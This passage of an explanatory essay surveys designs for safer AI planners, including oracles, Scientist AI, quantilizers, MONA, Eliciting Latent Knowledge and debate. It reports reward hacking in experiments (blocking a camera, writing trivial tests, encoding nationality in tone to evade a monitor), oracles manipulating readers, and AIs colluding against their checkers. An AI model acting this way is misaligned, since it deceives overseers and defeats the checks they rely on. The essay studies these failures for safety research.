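One commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought that an oracle might also steer people towards questions it could answer accurately. Another replied that an oracle has no incentive to influence later questions if it receives the whole reward for each answer at once. A third suggested that many copies might coordinate by giving answers that make each other's predictions come true. That would require a system that reasons about its copies in order to improve its score, which a route planner does not do.

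### Oracles that gain nothing from being read

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs that should be safe even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would rather escape than do anything else, and could give at least one answer that would get it released. An ordinary oracle would give that answer under these conditions.

Their *counterfactual oracle* relies on a random event called an erasure, which happens rarely:

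1. The operators ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits, measures the result, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The answer affects the reward only when no one reads it. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle has already received a reward of zero by the time they read it. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden, which in the bank example is 2%. The newspaper can then print that figure, which is accurate, and the depositors stay calm.

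The scoring has to reward the oracle for reporting what it really expects. Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the penalty is again the squared error. If the oracle answers 5, the penalty is 25 either way. If it answers 10, the penalty is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50. Every answer other than 5 has a higher average penalty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

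Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Under their rule, each company whose prediction was published earned 30% more than a perfect counterfactual oracle would have predicted. The network's error went to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned what each company would earn if nobody heard the prediction. This error is the tradeoff for removing the oracle's incentive to influence outcomes through its predictions.

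*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that if we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to prove false. Suppose its forecast is that an epidemic will kill 10,000 people, a figure that assumes nobody hears the warning. The authorities hear it and vaccinate everyone, and 500 people die. An oracle designed to be accurate after publication would have to find a number that would come true once people reacted to it. The paper's design keeps the erasures in the imagined world where the system plans, so they don't have to happen in reality.

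If real erasures happen 1% of the time, the operators have to ask about 10,000 questions to get 100 that count towards training, and they never see the answers to those 100. They also have to find out the truth in those cases. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment even though the oracle's answer stays hidden. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first can predict this, and its answer then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

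The scoring system is another weak point, since the design assumes that nothing the oracle outputs can manipulate it. An oracle that outputs a number probably can't manipulate an automatic measurement of a share price. It is harder to be sure that long answers can't manipulate a complicated judge that reads them.

The larger limitation is that the design suits predictions, not plans. Suppose the operators ask for a plan to cure a disease and want to reward the oracle if the plan works. During an erasure, they can find out only if something carries out the plan. The plan then affects the world in exactly the cases that determine the reward, so the search is again choosing actions by their consequences. The operators could instead ask the oracle to predict the results of various treatments and choose one themselves. But if they automate that choice over enough treatments, the loop of predicting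 and choosing is itself a planner.

### Oracles that can only say a little

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can give only answers from a fixed list, which in the most extreme version contains just *yes* and *no*. For longer answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. Choosing one of 1,024 answers conveys 10 bits, while a 3,000-character page in a 32-symbol alphabet can carry 15,000 bits, which leaves far more room for unexpected content.

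Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward from answers that people read and use. In one example, it is given a list of companies and has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward runs from 1 for the best company to 0 for the worst, so picking the one that comes 34th out of 100 earns 66/99, or two-thirds. People can invest on the oracle's advice and then reward it for the result.

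Operators can also reward an oracle for something they can only judge afterwards. To find the most promising research project on a list, they could fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgment of "better" can be entirely subjective, which makes this design more flexible than the counterfactual oracle but also means the oracle can earn the reward by impressing the operators.

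An oracle can still give self-fulfilling answers. Suppose one company's shares would rise 5% this week, another's 3%, and all others less. If the oracle's recommendation adds 4 points to whichever company it names, naming either of these two earns the full reward, because the first would rise 9% if named, and the second would rise 7% and overtake the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it.

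Short answers can also be dangerous in combination. If the operators trust only 5-bit messages but need 10 bits to pick one of 1,024 answers, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't check one half without the other, the reward depends on both, and two harmless halves could form one harmful message. The same could happen with one oracle whose reward covers a series of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want operators to check and reward each answer before asking the next question.

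That rule removes the incentive to combine answers, but it doesn't stop a user from combining them. Someone who asks 20 yes-or-no questions can pick out one plan from a million by halving the possibilities each time. With 15,000 such questions, they could get a whole page of text. If the questions are about which plan is most likely to work, the page will contain whatever a search for that plan would have found.

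Having an oracle choose from a short list limits what an unsuspecting user can receive. If every entry is a known drug, the answer can't contain instructions for bribing a regulator, though the drug may still have a side effect that nobody has looked for. The protection also depends on where the list came from. If another AI searched for the 1,024 most promising plans, the list may already include harmful ones, and the oracle only makes the final choice.

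### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*. It would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it, and wouldn't learn by imitating or pleasing people. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty to guard against confident predictions that are wrong.

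Suppose two theories fit the results of a drug trial. One has a 90% chance of being true, and predicts that 1% of patients will suffer liver damage. The other has a 10% chance, and predicts 50%. A system that relied on the likelier theory would report a 1% risk. Weighting both gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. The second theory deserves attention mainly because it would be so bad if it were true, and a system that reports only its best guess would never mention it. (The numbers are invented.)

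Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence but have little of the other two. It can help researchers understand their results and act as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build despite the risks. The guardrail estimates the chance that an agent's next action will do harm, and blocks the action if the chance is too high. With a limit of 2%, it would stop an agent from giving patients the drug in the example, while a guardrail that used only the likelier theory would allow it.

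An honest predictor can still help a malicious user, who might ask which of several ways to make a poison is most likely to work. Bengio and colleagues don't expect the design to prevent misuse by itself. It also doesn't stop somebody from generating actions, asking about the consequences of each, and sending the best to a program that carries it out. The guardrail is a response to this, but only for agents whose developers install it. A strong search can also get harmful plans past a guardrail. If the guardrail mistakenly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and an agent tries 10,000 different harmful plans, about ten will get through.

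Some of the older objections to tools and oracles apply here too. Companies have strong commercial reasons to sell agents. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get a planner that cares only about hypothetical problems, and the same doubt applies to a system trained to predict, which might turn out to pursue something else. A world model that works out new theories also has to decide which ones to investigate, so it contains a search, though not for plans. But that search scores theories by how well they explain the data, and deceiving a regulator doesn't improve a theory's score. This is the best reason to think the design removes more of the danger than tool AI does.

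Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. His later work with Richardson and others describes how to train a disinterested predictor, which would get no reward for ruining the bank. But this training doesn't settle what the predictor should answer when a question is about a world in which people read the answer. Both 2% and 99% would then be correct, so the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone. The user can avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing.

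### The designs compared

The table lists four failures that could still occur when people use each design as intended, or when a user adds a loop.

| Design | What it removes | Unseen side effects | Power-taking plans | Manipulated readers | User adds a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | the system's own action | remain unless the display mentions them | remain | avoided only if the scoring ignores how readers react | possible |
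| Oracle in a box | every action except answering | remain | remain | remain if answers earn reward for their effects | possible |
| Counterfactual oracle | reward for influencing readers | remain, but people can ask about them | not returned directly, since it only predicts | no incentive, if the scoring system is secure | possible, and rebuilds the planner |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | freedom to compose an answer | remain | only if the list contains them | limited, but self-fulfilling answers remain | possible, and short answers add up |
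| Scientist AI | lasting objectives and the training to please people | remain, but people can ask about them | only if someone searches for them with it | no incentive, if training works as intended | possible; the guardrail helps only where developers install it |

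## Limiting the search and checking its plans

Tool AI and boxed oracles do not weaken the search for plans. Developers can also limit how hard the search selects or change what it selects for. Failing that, people can check each plan before anyone follows it.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, worried about an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that crashes the market. At a 2016 workshop, she presented an alternative called the *quantilizer*. It ranks the candidate plans by score, then draws one at random from the best fraction *q* of the base distribution, such as the best 10%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, the base distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood.

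Quantilizing makes a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn. A 10% quantilizer draws only from the best 100, so each of those has a 1 in 100 chance, ten times what it was, and the rest have none.

Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times the harm it would do. If every probability grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*, and harm is never negative, the sum also grows by at most that factor:

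*expected harm with a quantilizer ≤ expected harm with the base distribution ÷ q*

The calculation doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds however badly the scoring function captures what people want. Taylor also showed that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any strategy with the same limit on harm. Under this limit, a strategy can't multiply the probability of any plan that could be the one harmful plan on the list by more than 1/*q*. The best strategy therefore raises the top plans to that limit and drops the rest, as the quantilizer does.

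In the easy task from the invented cases used with the Bayes formula, one candidate in a thousand is harmful and about one in a hundred succeeds, so *q* = 1% is enough to expect a successful plan. The chance of a harmful plan is then at most 0.1% ÷ 1%, or 10%. It would reach 10% only if all the harmful plans were in the top 1% of candidates. With the example's success rates, the actual chance is about 1%.

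On the hard task, two candidates in a million succeed. *q* has to be near 2 in 1,000,000 for us to expect success, which makes the bound 0.001 ÷ 0.000002, or 500. A probability can't be higher than 1, so the bound is useless. The table also covers the other two invented cases and adds one with better candidates. In that case, one candidate in a million is harmful, one harmless plan in 10,000 works, and one harmful plan in 1,000 works.

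| Case | *q* needed to expect success | Bound on the chance of harm | Actual chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 in 100 | 10% | about 1% |
| Hard task | 2 in 1,000,000 | none | about 50% |
| Hard task, smaller advantage for harmful plans | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | about 1% |
| Hard task, fewer harmful candidates | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | about 0.1% |
| Hard task, better candidates | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 0.001% |

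In two of the hard cases the search is fairly safe, but the bound can't show this because it allows for the worst possible scoring function. Someone who knew the scoring function well could do better, but quantilizers are meant for situations where nobody knows it that well.

An operator could keep *q* at 1% on the hard task and accept a 10% risk. The best 10,000 plans in a million would include only two that work, so a draw from them would produce a working plan about once in 5,000 tries. If the operator kept drawing until a plan worked, the repeated draws would amount to the strong search the quantilizer was meant to avoid.

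The last row of the table is the most encouraging because better candidates reduce both the harm that selection can multiply and the amount of selection needed. A planner that draws on the proposals of careful oncologists may therefore gain more safety from those proposals than from any choice of *q*. Such a source is hard to find for a task that no human has managed. Training on successful plans can also raise the share of harmful candidates, and a quantilizer that uses the trained model as its base distribution multiplies that larger share.

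Developers often generate several answers and keep the one with the best score, which is already close to quantilization. If they generate ten, no answer is more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the model's ordinary answers, which is reassuring if those are safe.

### Where the bound breaks down

One objection to any AI that settles for "good enough" is that it could build a second AI that maximizes the score, since that would be good enough too. A quantilizer can avoid this, because it rarely hands its task to a maximizer if the people whose actions make up its base distribution rarely do so. This protection gets weaker when language models generate the candidates, since the paperclip script in Veedrac's story was the kind of answer a helpful assistant might write.

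Repeated choices are harder to deal with. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with two options that are equally likely in the base distribution, and one particular sequence of choices is disastrous. That sequence comes up in about one in a million plans drawn from the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 50% at every step only doubles the chance of its preferred option each time, but if it prefers the wrong option at all 20 steps, the disaster is certain. Applying *q* = 50% once to complete plans would make the disaster at most twice as likely, or about one in 500,000. But this is only one bit of selection over the whole plan, which helps very little in finding a good one.

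Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee fails. He divided an action's true value into the explicit score and everything the score leaves out. Suppose the part left out can only lower the true value, and lowers it by *k* points on average in human demonstrations. A quantilizer that chooses from the best fraction *q* of the demonstrations then has an average true value of at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. For example, if *k* is 1, the best tenth of the demonstrations scores 50 on average, and the best hundredth scores 60, then choosing from the best tenth guarantees at least 50 − 10 = 40 points, while choosing from the best hundredth guarantees only 60 − 100 = −40.

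The guarantee disappears if the unmeasured effects of plans can be very good as well as very bad. If half of all ordinary plans lose 1,000 points in ways nobody measures and the other half gain 1,000, the average is zero and the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer might select only the losing half. Carey proved that in this situation only plain imitation of the demonstrations keeps a guarantee. Taylor had found a similar problem when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, as plans for curing cancer may well have.

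Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading score. A car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line, but it got points for being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to travel, but it got points for leaning forward. A pinball player got the normal score, but the designer didn't want it to collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks.

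The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and did better than the maximizers on the true objective every time. Compared with systems that imitated all the demonstrations, they did much better on the hopping task when they used the best 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, and quantilization didn't beat imitation there. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

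### Rewarding steps that the overseer understands

Another approach leaves the search as strong as before but changes the scoring. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from *reward hacking*, which is specification gaming where the measure of success is a training reward. They are most concerned with hacks that need several steps, none of which would work alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these, because it rewards each action for everything that follows from it:

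*ordinary training: value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards*

*MONA: value of an action = reward now + the overseer's approval*

The overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. They proved that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current step.

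The simplest experiment in the MONA paper takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The system gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the system to push in just one. But if the system blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intended solution takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30. The first earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points, and the second earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. Systems trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the one trained with MONA didn't.

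In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards in training, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written. Both models tried writing overly simple tests during training, but only the ordinarily trained model was rewarded for it.

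In the last experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version alone. The applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so the model had an incentive to pass the nationality along. A monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it emphasized how little money was left after expenses. The monitor almost never flagged this. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

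Farquhar and colleagues also found that the protection breaks easily. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based approval of each rewritten application on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The model quickly went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because that now earned approval. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards.

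MONA's drawback is that the overseer also withholds reward from good ideas it doesn't understand. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's AI systems and think developers should monitor those systems more closely instead. They expect MONA to become useful when AI is much more capable and people can no longer trust their measurements of its results.

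MONA works better for agents than for planners that output a complete plan in one answer. Such a plan counts as a single step, however many actions it contains, and MONA doesn't prevent a single step from gaining approval by misleading the overseer. A developer could ask for the plan one piece at a time and have the overseer rate each piece. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but this leaves open how large that is for a plan.

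### Reading the plans before following them

A researcher who asks an oracle for plans to cure cancer might expect to read them and discard the unfriendly ones. Raemon objects in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that people might not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that if they read every plan carefully, they might have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth agrees with both objections.

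How many plans people would have to read depends on what the search filters out. In the invented hard case, half of the plans that work are harmless. If the search returns only plans that work, a reviewer will need to read two on average to find a harmless one. If the search can't filter out plans that don't work, only about one plan in a million will work and be harmless. At ten minutes per plan, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 80 years to read a million plans.

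Once the search can pick out the plans that work, a reviewer's mistakes matter more than the time spent reading plans. Suppose a reviewer accepts every harmless plan and mistakenly accepts one harmful plan in a hundred. If half of the plans are harmful, about 1% of the accepted ones will be. But if training has raised the harmful share to 99.9%, then 1,000 plans include 999 harmful ones and one harmless one. The reviewer accepts the harmless plan and about ten harmful ones, so about 91% of the accepted plans are harmful, even though the reviewer is as careful as before. The error rate would probably rise too if the planner had learned from earlier reviews, because selecting for approval favors plans whose harms are hard to see.

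In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't check a strong AI's plans. He considers plans for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. If people can't already do this themselves, he argues, the plan must rely on something they don't know, if only the fact that this sequence of actions works, so they can't reliably predict everything else the plan will do. He thinks an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in the relevant field.

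Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the complete design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. Human minds are also poorly understood, so he expects a superintelligence to be able to manipulate people in ways they wouldn't recognize even if they saw the whole strategy.

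Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong, and clearly overconfident, about how hard checking is. He argued that in almost every area of research and development, it is much easier to verify a good idea than to come up with it. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

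The two of them may be talking about different kinds of checking. People can usually check whether something does what its inventor promises. A thirteenth-century visitor could feel the cold air without understanding how it was made. Checking that something has no other effects is much harder. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners for about four decades when chemists worked out, in 1974, that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. The engineers understood refrigeration well, and no one was trying to deceive them.

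Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for plans that people can test on a small scale and abandon if something goes wrong, such as many steps in medical research. The argument is weaker for a plan that takes effect everywhere at once, or whose harms appear years later. Yudkowsky sets a very high standard when he asks people to understand all of a plan's effects, since they don't meet it for their own plans either. But they have some experience of how human plans go wrong, which they would lack for plans from a much stronger search.

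### A camera that shows the diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines a case where the AI has information about the harm and the reviewer doesn't. In its example, an AI controls the doors and other machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and a person watches through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted video looks best to the person.

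Most videos that show the diamond in its place come from sequences that protect it, but a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera produces the same video. Nothing in the search favors one sequence over the other, and when protecting the diamond is difficult, the picture may be easier to arrange. In the grid experiment, the system blocked the camera to collect a reward. A single search over complete plans can select the same kind of trick even though it has no goals.

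To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations. The report asks how to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" according to what it knows. Developers can train a part of the AI, the *reporter*, on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would then do equally well:

- One translates the AI's own knowledge. When the thief leaves a picture, it answers *no*.
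- One predicts what a person who saw the video would believe. When the thief leaves a picture, it answers *yes*.

If people labeled the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers on them, so training can't select the honest one. They disagree only in the cases that matter, where people are fooled. Adding more cameras helps, but a strong enough search may find a sequence of actions that fools them all. The report describes several ways to make the honest reporter more likely, such as penalizing answers that take more computation, and a situation in which each fails.

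Yudkowsky similarly wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows a rule about webcam images that would guarantee the world behind them is safe. He called this a fact about the environment, not about the particular system doing the optimizing. It therefore applies to a planner without goals, whereas some of his other objections to checking depend on an AI wanting to deceive people.

Solving the diamond problem would make checking plans much easier. Someone with an honest reporter could ask whether a plan for curing cancer involves lying to a regulator, even if the plan didn't mention it. The reporter still wouldn't reveal harms that the AI had failed to predict. Unlike the vault's designers, people checking a cancer plan also won't always know which questions to ask.

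### Other AI systems as critics

Reviewers can also ask another AI, called a *critic*, to list a plan's flaws, which a person can then check one at a time. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Each gets a reward for winning, so if one proposes a plan that hides deaths from a regulator, the other gains by pointing this out. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

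A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues gave this hope some support. Language models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who hadn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could back up their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story. There is no such text to check for the consequences of a plan that nobody has carried out, so disagreements about them are harder to settle.

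*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often weaker systems could successfully supervise stronger ones as the gap in ability widens, with a series of intermediate systems to help if needed. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten times as often as they lose. They estimated that, with a gap of that size, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in debates and 10% of the time in a game where the stronger system hides a flaw in computer code. The code game is probably closer to checking a technical plan. The estimates depend on curves fitted to the results of games, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real plans.

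A dishonest debater can also win by breaking its argument into a hundred small claims, one of them false, so that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find the error. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Their proof that honesty can win covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof is mathematical and doesn't show how well language models would debate.

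Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate instead of exposing each other. In his example, one AI designs nanomachines and another checks the design. The first AI could hide code for a new superintelligence in the design, and that superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs. Christiano answers that developers can keep training until they find a system that raises convincing objections to other systems' proposals, so they don't have to rely on what the AIs want.

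Yudkowsky's example doesn't apply if neither AI has lasting goals, because a critic that stops after printing its objections would gain nothing from half the universe. But the critic may still miss the planner's mistakes, since two models that learned from the same text will often have the same blind spots. A search that uses the critic's judgment as part of its score will then favor plans with flaws the critic misses. Developers can make this less likely by keeping the critic out of the planner's training and out of the scoring.

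METR had a model read the Hugging Face transcripts, and the model may have shared blind spots with some of the agents in them, which were copies of it. The transcripts at least described an attack that had already happened, whereas a critic of a cancer plan would have to predict one.
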